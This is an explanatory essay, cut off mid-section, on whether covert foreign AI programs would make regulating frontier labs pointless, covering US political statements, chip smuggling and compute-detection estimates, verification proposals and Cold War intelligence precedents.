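# The argument that secret foreign programs make regulating AI labs pointless

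## What does the argument say, and who makes it?

The secret-program argument is that legal limits on the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) achieve nothing, because foreign governments or intelligence agencies will keep building the same technology in secret. It is closely related to a much more common objection, that regulation will make the United States lose its lead over China.

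Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made the common objection to slowing AI development on September 15, 2026. Three days earlier, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Johnson told reporters that there could be no moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China", and that the companies could regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). His objection doesn't depend on secrecy. The secret-program argument adds the claim that the Chinese effort that matters is one Americans can't see.

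The argument concerns frontier labs, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lab rules are the legal duties a government puts on these firms, such as safety testing, incident reports, security standards, audits and limits on development. Some rules burden a lab far more than others. A law that makes a lab publish its safety plan, as California's SB 53 has done since the start of 2026, takes staff time and creates some legal exposure. A cap on the computing power ("compute") that a lab may use to train a model restricts one of the main things that make models better. People on both sides often argue about a rule like the safety plan while thinking of something like the cap.

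### The steps of the argument

Set out in full, it runs like this:

1. A rival state runs, or will run, an advanced AI program that outsiders cannot observe.
2. Lab rules slow the domestic labs but not that program.
3. The gravest danger is what the rival does with a lead. Or, if the danger lies in the technology itself, the rival builds the dangerous system anyway.
4. So lab rules cost something and prevent nothing.

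People who make this argument rarely spell out all of it, and they argue least for the claim that a hidden program exists. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, is an exception. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, which gives his personal opinion, he suggested that a high-security military complex in southwest Beijing, about ten times the size of the Pentagon, could conceal a huge data centre for training AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). He granted that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but added that a government committed to a covert program would try to hide the evidence.

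That addition is reasonable, but it changes what would count as a test of the claim. If the program would hide its traces, finding none is evidence against it only to the extent that the hiding might have failed. So a lack of evidence can neither settle the claim nor support it. The harder a program of that size is to hide, the more strongly a search that finds nothing counts against it.

The argument claims that rules slow domestic labs and that the rival's program keeps its pace. The first claim is nearly true by definition for a cap on training. It needs more explanation for a rule that labs publish a safety plan, because a lab that publishes one still has the same chips and researchers. The second claim assumes that the rival's program doesn't depend on American progress. If the program copies American models or methods, slower progress at the American frontier gives it less to copy.

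The two versions of the danger in step 3 come from different worries. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had the rival in mind when he told a House committee on September 15, 2026, "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", as Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reported. Someone with that worry can believe that AI is perfectly controllable and still dread a Chinese lead. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control has no reason to find an American lead comforting in itself. The argument has force for that person only if the dangerous system arrives from abroad at about the same time whatever American law requires. A person can consistently hold both worries, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

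The claim that regulation would "prevent nothing" is the easiest part of the argument to refute. It would be false if a rule averted a single serious harm at home, even if everything said about the rival were true.

### Useless, harmful, or badly designed

Three conclusions tend to travel together in this debate, and they need different support.

One version of the argument is that rules for AI labs are useless. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, came close to saying this in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, a collection of expert reactions from September 14, 2026. He said that with the United States and China both pressing ahead, calls for a slowdown "don't have much bite", and that restrictions adopted by only one country or company will have a very hard time holding. But he did not say restrictions would always be pointless. He compared the moment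 to the nuclear arms race, in which rivals eventually began to discuss limits.

Another argument is that rules do more harm than good. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three ways a pause would make catastrophe more likely: safety researchers would have to test their ideas on weaker models; the eventual jump in capability could be more sudden and leave immense power with a few AI systems; and research would move underground and to countries with looser rules. Only the last of these involves hidden programs, so a reader could reject the secret-program argument and still think a pause is a bad idea.

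The argument's mildest conclusion, which many people who want a slowdown accept, is that governments must design rules with rivals in mind. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that any agreement with China needs "ironclad verifiability" or must be limited enough that a breach would not be militarily fatal. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, wants Washington to negotiate a freeze with Beijing for the same reason.

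The confusion usually arises when a speaker establishes that foreign rivals matter, which almost nobody disputes, and the audience concludes that rules are futile. To justify that conclusion, the speaker would have to show that the rules in question prevent no harm worth preventing. Even accurate remarks about China's progress don't show that.

### Open rivals and hidden ones

China's best-known AI developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, release models that anyone can test, so US experts can estimate the gap between Chinese and US models. It is perhaps six months or less, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article published in The Philadelphia Inquirer in August 2026. The claim about open competition concerns that gap and how rules would change it. A covert program's models can't be tested this way, so anyone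 who believes such a program exists has to infer its size from chips, electricity, construction and budgets, or assume it.

A reply that answers the general objection may not answer the secret-program argument. In April 2023 Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* mockingly called the general objection the "Because China" argument. It replied that Beijing was being cautious too, since its new AI rules were, on the columnist Ezra Klein's account, much more restrictive than anything the United States or Europe were considering. That is a decent reply to someone worried about Chinese companies, but it does little against the secret-program argument. The article more or less conceded this when it said that the insecurities that lead Xi Jinping to restrain AI in public presumably lead him to intensify it in government research labs.

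Speakers switch between the two claims without saying so. Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing* reports two comments made to POLITICO. Justin Boitano of the chipmaker Nvidia said that if America slows, "the rest of the world isn't going to slow down". Brad Medairy of the defence contractor Booz Allen said that the train had already left the station and that adversary programs were moving quickly. The comments sound alike, but "the rest of the world" includes companies with public products and published prices, while "adversary programs" suggests something military that a contractor might know about and the reader does not. Chinese firms keep releasing strong models, which supports Boitano's claim and makes Medairy's seem more plausible without really supporting it. *AI pause will likely backfire* does something similar in a single bullet point, which says research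 would go "underground" and also to laxer countries, though a lab that moves to a laxer country may be entirely visible.

Some cases are only partly secret. Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* reported that on September 8, 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese AI companies of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models, potentially "with Chinese government awareness". If the accusation is right, these companies operate openly but keep some of their methods secret, which is still far from a separate state program at the frontier.

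The most careful version of the secret-program argument supposes that states would sign an agreement and then cheat. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) makes this case with a passage from the group's earlier article in the journal *Telecommunications Policy*. According to the passage, a moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply. The United States, Israel, China, the European Union, Russia and India would be unlikely to trust one another that far, or to open their advanced software and hardware to foreign inspectors, and each would have "a strong incentive to defect". The argument requires only that states could build secret programs later, not that any exist today. It also concerns a worldwide halt. A domestic law on incident reports doesn't depend on Russian compliance, so anyone using the argument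 against such a law has more to prove.

In another version of the argument, the suspected secret program belongs to one's own government. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten worried not about China but that a US intelligence or military agency "would secretly defect from any pause". In a stronger form, if a law stopped only the commercial labs, military research would become the frontier by default, behind classification rules that no treaty inspector could get past. Any rule that binds only companies does leave this gap. But because the gap is in domestic law, a legislature can at least try to close it by extending the rule to its own government's agencies, which it cannot do to China's.

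The available evidence on American agencies also runs against the idea that they already have something better in the basement. In 2026 the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products after a dispute over how the military could use them. Senior officials at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive US networks, argued that without Anthropic's Mythos model they would find it far harder to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and the agency kept its access. An agency sitting on a superior secret model would have had less reason to plead. (It might plead as cover, but that is the sort of explanation that can rescue any claim about secrets.)

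### Four episodes, 2023 to 2026

The appeal to China is older than the current models. In 2023, the newsletter Navigating AI Risks collected earlier uses of it. Mark Zuckerberg, then running Facebook, told a congressional hearing on data privacy that American companies had to be able to innovate in areas like facial recognition or fall behind Chinese competitors. A trade association whose members included Google and Amazon warned in 2021 that antitrust bills would undermine US technology leadership. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued for waiting until something bad happened before regulating AI, and told his interviewer that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". None of them was responding to a proposal to pause AI, but the argument was already available when one came.

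In March 2023, Elon Musk and many others signed an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. A Microsoft executive, whom Nonzero quotes without naming, told a Vox reporter that he did not believe "for a moment" that the institutions in China competing with America would slow down because America did. In April, experts warned a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee that a halt would give China the chance to set the global standard, according to Fox News. Gizmodo reported that the witnesses considered smart regulation paramount but thought a full pause would be a mistake.

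Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, called a pause impractical but saw the foreign threat as the best reason for one, whereas others at the hearing gave it as the reason not to pause. He told the senators that he lay awake worrying about AI applied to new cyber and biological weapons, and that the models involved would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American technology. In testimony quoted by Defense Daily, he said the strongest argument for a pause was that the labs needed to get their own cybersecurity in order.

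In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and submit to audits. Opponents raised competition with China, but they also talked a great deal about the effect on start-ups and open-source developers, and about companies leaving the state. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that rules for frontier models should be federal because of their implications for national security and American competitiveness. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September but gave a different reason, that it singled out models by cost and size when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

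In 2025 the target became state AI laws in general. In May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. President Trump revived the idea on November 19, demanding "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and warning that China could "easily catch" the United States otherwise, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). This argument is about how many sets of rules a company must follow. If foreign programs made regulating labs pointless, a single federal standard would be pointless too.

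The argument about Chinese competition had its clearest practical success in May 2026, when Trump dropped a draft executive order that would have required AI companies to submit their models for a government safety review. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, his former AI adviser David Sacks and others had persuaded him that the 90-day review was too strict and would give Chinese competitors an advantage. By August, after Mythos had alarmed officials, the administration was telling the labs that it would review new models after all, though it exempted open models, which include many Chinese models.

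In September, senior government figures made the argument repeatedly within a single week. Bessent said on September 8, before Amodei's essay appeared, that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Bloomberg read the remark as aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. On September 13 Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it so, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The same day Johnson warned on CNN that "China will overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later Johnson made his remarks on self-regulation and Bessent gave his testimony, in which he added that the large labs must not be allowed "regulatory capture", meaning rules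 bent to suit the companies they govern.

In their reported remarks, all three argued from a visible race and a lead they wanted to keep, not from a hidden program. They did not consistently say that rules achieve nothing. Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation, and Johnson wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", the Associated Press reported. They held that slowing down would do more harm than good, but were vague about lighter rules.

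Chinese commentators were suspicious of the Americans in turn. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who applied the American argument about China to the United States and said that no company would actually slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

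By October Bessent was also preparing to deal with Beijing. In *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, Brown (2026) covered Bessent's interview with Axios and reported that the United States would propose the system. An official who thought every arrangement with China was worthless would be unlikely to pursue one, but such a system relies on what each government chooses to report, so it would not expose a program that either wanted to hide.

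Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reported that Chinese AI experts have also rejected the calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow frontier development, and have argued for pursuing safety alongside innovation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputed the common intuition that China would continue at about its present rate and eventually take the lead. It disputed this both for limits on what American labs may use to build models, such as compute, and for delays before they release models they have already built. It discussed the Chinese labs that compete openly.

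## Could a program large enough to match the leading labs stay hidden?

A covert program has to train its models on the same kinds of machines that DeepSeek and OpenAI use. It needs hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, electricity to run them, cooling, and people who have trained large models before. Some of these are much easier to hide than others, and all of them are easier to hide in small amounts.

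### How big it would have to be

The largest AI supercomputers of early 2025 had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and used as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The compute used to train the most notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. A hidden program that caught up would have to keep growing, and keep hiding that growth, to stay level, unless its methods improved much faster than everyone else's.

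Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), based on Nvidia's H100 chip. A hundred thousand H100s draw roughly 130 megawatts (MW), including their servers and cooling. By the end of 2025 a leading lab had several times that much compute. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI had about 660,000 H100e. The study's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China by then happens to be the same, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

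At the H100 rate, 660,000 H100e would draw about 860 MW, less than the largest single AI site in the United States. The smuggled chips probably draw less, because many are from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which uses less power per H100e. Epoch AI thinks the 660,000 H100e consists of about 466,000 physical chips, which would draw around 600 MW if each used only as much power as an H100. Each Blackwell chip uses more than that, so the total is between about 600 and 860 MW.

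So a covert program on the scale of a leading lab could fit on a single site no larger than some that already exist.

### Power and heat

Satellite photographs of a data centre under construction show the halls, the substation, the new power lines and the cooling equipment. Analysts can use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the chips will draw, but they can't see what the chips are computing. China is building a lot of data centres, and a hall that trains a military model looks much like one that serves video.

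Public lists are of limited help in finding a hidden program. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* collected public data on more than 500 systems worldwide and estimated that this covered only 10–20% of what exists. Most of the rest presumably belongs to owners who have not announced it. A covert site could sit among these unlisted systems for a long time without anyone outside government noticing. Intelligence agencies have better cameras and more analysts, but they don't publish their lists.

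Digging the site into a mountain hides the halls but not the years of excavation, and it makes the heat harder to deal with. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so 860 MW of heat has to leave the mountain. Satellites with thermal cameras can detect warm air at a vent or a plume of warm water in a lake, but they are less effective if the heat goes into a big river. Mixed into a flow of 10,000 cubic metres a second, 860 MW would warm the water by about 0.02°C, though it would be warmer close to the outfall.

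A site beneath a large hydroelectric dam would be about the best hiding place, because it would have such a river and its own power supply, and so might need no new transmission lines. But few dams have most of a gigawatt to spare, so foreign analysts would have only a short list to watch, and a dam that delivered much less power than its river should produce would look suspicious.

Grid analysis compares the power a region generates with what its known users consume. It is unlikely to reveal a hidden program at the national level. An 860 MW load uses about 7.5 terawatt-hours over a full year, less than a tenth of one percent of China's electricity use, and ordinary errors in the statistics could hide it. The method works better on a single valley or substation, where the same load would be one of the largest.

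A state could also put the chips inside a factory that already draws enough power. An aluminium smelter that makes half a million tonnes a year uses very roughly 770 MW, day and night, which is similar to the load of a large data centre. But electricity that runs the chips can't also make aluminium, so the site would have to draw extra power or stop producing metal. If it stopped, it would no longer need ore, though managers could fake the deliveries for a while. The disguise works best against an analyst who looks only at electricity use.

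Alternatively, the program could be spread across many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that advances in distributed training would let many data centres act as one, so sites of perhaps 5,000 chips could together do a large training run. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6.5 MW, which hardly anyone would notice. But it would take 132 such sites to reach 660,000 chips. Each would need staff, guards and a connection to the others, so every added site would increase the chance that one of them exposes the rest.

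Scher and Thiergart advised governments to track chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers", partly because of distributed training. They were writing for governments that want to enforce an agreement, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants one, so it would have helped their case to claim that satellites could find everything.

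### Following the chips

Only a few companies in the world can make advanced AI chips, so an investigator can estimate the most chips a country could have before finding any of them. No program in that country, hidden or not, could have more chips than that maximum.

Counting chips can show that some are missing without showing how they are being used, as happened with Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reporting, which Epoch AI used in its study, put the company's imports at 136,000 or more Nvidia processors by November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has established where the other 50,000 or so went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

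Customs records are a weaker barrier. Chinese sellers have described using shell companies abroad and relabelling shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk extended that work through 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 is higher mainly because it assumes a larger share of newer chips. The three estimates aren't really independent, since ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both borrowed from the CNAS model.

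Epoch AI reached its number by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips reported missing in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100e, and scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000. The first estimate depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI put at about a quarter, with a range from 10% to 80%. It based that share partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud because there is little other evidence to use, so a large part of the estimate is a guess about how well smugglers hide.

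Both sides of the argument can use these figures. Several hundred thousand restricted chips got past American export controls, so customs officers would not stop a covert program. Yet outsiders learned roughly how many chips there were, and even some of the prices, partly because selling them isn't illegal inside China, so the sellers advertise. A state program that bought through its own front companies would not need to advertise. Epoch AI made some allowance for this by assuming that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass the dealers.

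The smuggled chips also seem to have gone to many buyers. One vendor told *The New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. To build one hidden rival to xAI from this trade, the state would have to be the real buyer behind most of it, or take chips from companies that are already short of them and would notice the loss.

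Any given chip has a one-in-four chance of being caught, but a program that needs many deliveries is more likely to have at least one discovered. If ten deliveries each had an independent one-in-four chance of discovery, at least one would be discovered about 94% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a state that hides one delivery well will probably hide the next one the same way. Seizing a delivery also doesn't show which program it was meant for.

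Chips made in China don't cross a border, so foreign analysts have to estimate their number from the factories' equipment, the supply of memory and the products that reach the market. Some could go to data centres that outsiders don't know about. This gap in the method is real but limited for now, because Huawei's peak production will still fall well short of Chinese demand, according to IFP, a think tank that argues against selling more American chips to China.

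Epoch AI treats 660,000 H100e as about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which puts the total at about 22 million. Its figures imply that China had about 2 million, including the smuggled chips.

### Hiding the work instead of the building

A government could avoid most of these problems by running the secret project inside a publicly known data centre. It would not need to dig a tunnel or disguise the site as a smelter. A cloud company would report that some of its halls were in use by customers.

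Satellites are nearly useless for detecting AI training disguised as other computing work. Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to tell the two apart from outside measurements such as power consumption, at least if a capable state was trying to fool inspectors. Access to the code would help a lot, but a state hiding a program won't offer it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four ways to check on AI developers: audits by people, software records, hardware that attests to what it has been doing, and protection for whistleblowers. Of these, only whistleblower protection can do much when a developer refuses to cooperate.

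The cap on chips still applies, because open projects can't use the chips that a secret project takes. Outsiders could therefore be fairly sure that China had no hidden program ten times the size of its known industry, but they would be quite unsure whether a tenth of that industry was working for the army.

A secret program would also have to hide its researchers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses a rough estimate that plausibly tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. The skills needed to advance the frontier are rare, and some of the people who have them have studied or worked abroad and have colleagues who would wonder where they had gone. If a number of them stopped publishing and changed jobs at once, a foreign intelligence service would have a lead to investigate. It could also intercept messages, follow payments for chip rentals and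 hiring, and try to recruit an insider.

Scher suggests rewarding people who reveal a secret program. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A Chinese engineer would take a much greater risk than an American accountant, so Scher also proposes asylum for the whistleblower's family.

Human sources can miss a hidden program. A security service can keep staff from travelling and tell most of them very little about their work. In an open data centre, the technicians may believe they are serving an ordinary customer. Defectors choose when to come forward, which may be years too late. The number of people who must know is also likely to fall as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher notes that copies of a model are much harder to detect than human researchers, and a foreign government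 cannot recruit them by offering to bring their families out of the country.

### How much could China hide from an agreement?

The best-known estimate of how much compute China could divert to a covert project comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to count and monitor each other's chips. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, as quoted in a comment on the group's follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*.

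The estimate assumes that the agreement is in force, that the United States carries out its side competently, and that China is also competent and starts diverting chips a year before the deal. The figure is for what China would hold when the deal begins. "Hidden" means only that Washington has no "unambiguous evidence of violation", so American officials might strongly suspect the project and even know roughly where it was.

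The commenter gave the median as 1.5 million H100e, and someone from the project's side replied that this figure did not account for detection. The commenter understandably found that hard to reconcile with the supplement's wording. Both statements can be true if the estimate covers the year of diverting chips but leaves out the chance that somebody discovers the covert project once it is running. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

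The Plan A estimate covers only chips that would stay missing after both governments had gone through the manufacturers' sales records and visited the sites. Smugglers have already moved about 3% of the world's compute into China, more than twice the top of the estimate's range, but many of those chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors under an agreement could find them.

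At the end of 2025, 0.1–1.4% of the world's stock of AI chips was about 22,000 to 310,000 H100 equivalents. Even the top of that range is less than half of what xAI had. These figures only illustrate the scale, because no agreement existed in 2025 and nobody was counting chips. Without an agreement, China could hide more than 1.4% if it wanted to.

A project with hidden chips would also need time to become dangerous. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a project with a tenth of the compute would go through the period of rapid AI self-improvement about six times more slowly (80% range, 3.5 to 8). In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander summarises the group's view that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander helped write Plan A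 and admires it, so he isn't an independent check on the figure. The estimate of more than a decade also depends on the rest of the plan working, including its limits on the spread of new methods that a hidden project could use.

### Why hide at all?

A country has reason to hide a program if someone would stop it, but no treaty currently limits how much AI China may develop, and Beijing advertises much of what it builds. ICDS (2025), an Estonian defence think tank, was able to write a critical assessment of China's national data-centre strategy, including its logistical problems. OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower* reported that 15 companies, including Huawei, have built data centres in the city of Wuhu with a total investment of $37 billion.

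Under these conditions, secrecy mostly makes a program smaller. The builders have to avoid the best sites and most of the suppliers, and they can't recruit openly or rent out spare capacity to help pay for the program. They also have to take chips from a national stock that is already too small. China has perhaps 9% of the world's AI compute based on Epoch AI's smuggling figures, or 15% based on an earlier Epoch AI estimate that OODA Loop cites. The United States has about three-quarters. IFP calculated that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China would. There has been a lot of smuggling, so the real gap is narrower, but chips are still scarce in China.

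A government that badly wanted to win would be more likely to pool all its computing power. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an all-out American national project could bring together about 27 million H100 equivalents. That is about forty times the median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China, and a project that size could not be disguised as an aluminium smelter.

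Secrecy does make surprise possible. A military might value that greatly if, for instance, it had a model that could break into an enemy's networks and wanted to keep the enemy from patching them. Beijing also has a reason to hide smuggled chips, since a visible hall full of them would invite tighter export controls. So China quite plausibly has secret AI projects. But a state can hide what a model can do without hiding the computers, so surprise is a much weaker reason to keep the country's main AI effort secret.

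An agreement that capped AI development would change this by giving China a much stronger reason to hide a program above the cap, since running one openly would be a violation. The governments would also search much harder for hidden programs, using inspectors and chip counts, and they might promise not to obstruct each other's satellites and signals interception. Arms-control treaties from SALT I to New START included such a promise, calling these methods "national technical means."

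### The part that fits in a cupboard

Better models come from better ideas as well as more compute. Scher cites a 2025 investigation by Barnett, which found that researchers had developed around half of the algorithmic advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than 8 H100e. A university department could have that much computing power. Scher calls an amount that small "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

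This is the best evidence that part of a serious AI effort could stay secret indefinitely. Scher also thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with much of a physical footprint. Scher, who wrote the 2024 report with Thiergart, wants governments to be able to enforce a ban on this kind of research, so he has no motive to exaggerate how hard it is to detect.

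The investigation counted advances, but some matter far more than others, so half of the advances doesn't mean half of the progress. Scher also reports that ideas that do well in small experiments often work less well in large models, and that several of the most important ones have a different effect at large scale. A hidden team with eight chips could develop a promising method, but it would need a much bigger cluster to test whether the method worked at the frontier, and another to train a model with it.

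The most plausible covert program seems to be a small team that keeps its ideas secret and occasionally borrows a large, known data centre. Such a team could produce a nasty surprise, but occasional use would not be enough to match the leading labs, which test and train at large scale all year round.

It is still unclear how large those tests have to be, and Scher says nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research. If a shortage matters little, the physical traces in this section are less useful than they seem. Public research on detection is also new. Cankaya's *Are you secretly training AI?*, a four-week course project from 2024, explored the basic feasibility of detecting hidden training runs.

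### An illustration: what silence proves

Suppose, as a made-up example, that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a covert program as large as a leading lab's. They look for signs of it and find none. How far they should lower their estimate depends on how likely they would have been to notice such a program if it existed.

If they would notice a real program 80% of the time, they would miss it 20% of the time. The chance that it exists and they missed it is 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.02. The chance that it doesn't exist is 0.90, and in that case they find nothing (leaving false alarms aside). So the probability that it exists, given that they found nothing, is

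0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.90) ≈ 2%.

If they would notice a real program only 30% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.90), or about 7%, so finding nothing lowers their estimate only slightly from 10%.

| Chance of noticing a real program | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 17% |
| 30% | 7% | 41% |

Two people can therefore disagree about whether a hidden program exists even when neither has seen evidence of one, because they began with different estimates of how likely it was or because they differ on how likely a search would be to find it. If a major intelligence agency is searching, a detection chance of about 80% seems reasonable for a separate complex with several hundred thousand chips, and closer to 30%, or lower, for a project inside a known data centre.

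Members of the public should assume a lower chance of detection than the agency does, because they hear only what somebody decides to tell them. Epoch AI notes that a long time passed between the US Commerce Department's hold on shipments to one suspected front company and the indictment that made the allegations public. The chance of detection also depends on how hard anyone has looked. Webster described his own search for signs of a data centre at the Beijing military complex as preliminary and non-specialist. Almost nobody would notice a team with eight H100s, so finding no sign of one barely changes the 10% estimate.

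## How have past claims about secret state programs turned out?

By June 1961, American intelligence analysts had spent almost four years looking for Soviet intercontinental missiles and had found hardly any. They wrote that the Soviet Union either had not built many or was hiding them well in places the Americans had not yet photographed. Within three months, largely using satellite photographs, they concluded that it had built few. Anyone who looks for a covert AI program and finds nothing has to choose between the same two explanations.

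Suspicions about secret state programs can end in different ways, as four cases show: the missile gap, the Soviet biological weapons program, Iraq's weapons, and the secret discoveries of government cryptographers. These cases can't be used to estimate how often such suspicions are correct. People remember them because they ended dramatically but mostly forget suspicions that came to nothing, and nobody can list the programs that are still secret.

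### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first Sputnik a few weeks later. That December, American analysts judged that the Soviet missile program might be on a "crash" basis. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact.

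*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, compares what the agencies projected in February 1960 with what the Soviet Union turned out to have.

| Date | Projected ICBM launchers | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 91 |

Analysts mainly misjudged Soviet intentions. The Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, so they assumed it would deploy the missile widely. But the SS-6 needed enormous support facilities, and crews could not keep it fueled for long, so Soviet leaders decided to build only a few and wait for a better missile. Estimates of how many they could build were so misleading because they chose to build far fewer.

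Some CIA analysts had noticed that the signs of a big program were missing. Using information from American contractors who built missile bases, they estimated that 500 operational missiles might require up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories, but they had seen no evidence of work on that scale. A working group checked about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range. In their next estimate (State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate*), the agencies conceded that they could not positively identify any operational launch site.

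Air Force intelligence instead took the same lack of evidence to mean that the Americans were failing to find the missiles, and it raised its projection for mid-1963 from 640 to 700. This wasn't absurd, since U-2 spy planes had never covered large parts of the Soviet Union. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the suspected sites, and the flights stopped.

Satellites began returning usable film that August. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force practically didn't exist. By September the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, as reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented, putting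 the number at about 50.

The satellites had covered only a little more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and had found two complexes that nobody had suspected. They also confirmed that the Soviet Union had shorter-range missiles on some 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within range of Europe. So the Soviet missile force was large, as the Americans had believed, but they had been mistaken about which missiles were in it.

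By then the mistake had affected policy. John Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and early in 1961 his administration sped up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programs. The build-up continued after the gap turned out not to exist, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Fear of the gap made it much harder to argue for fewer, though it was not the only reason for building them.

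### Biopreparat and the American renunciation

President Nixon announced on November 25, 1969 that the United States was giving up offensive biological weapons. The army destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities. In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspection, but the superpowers removed both provisions.

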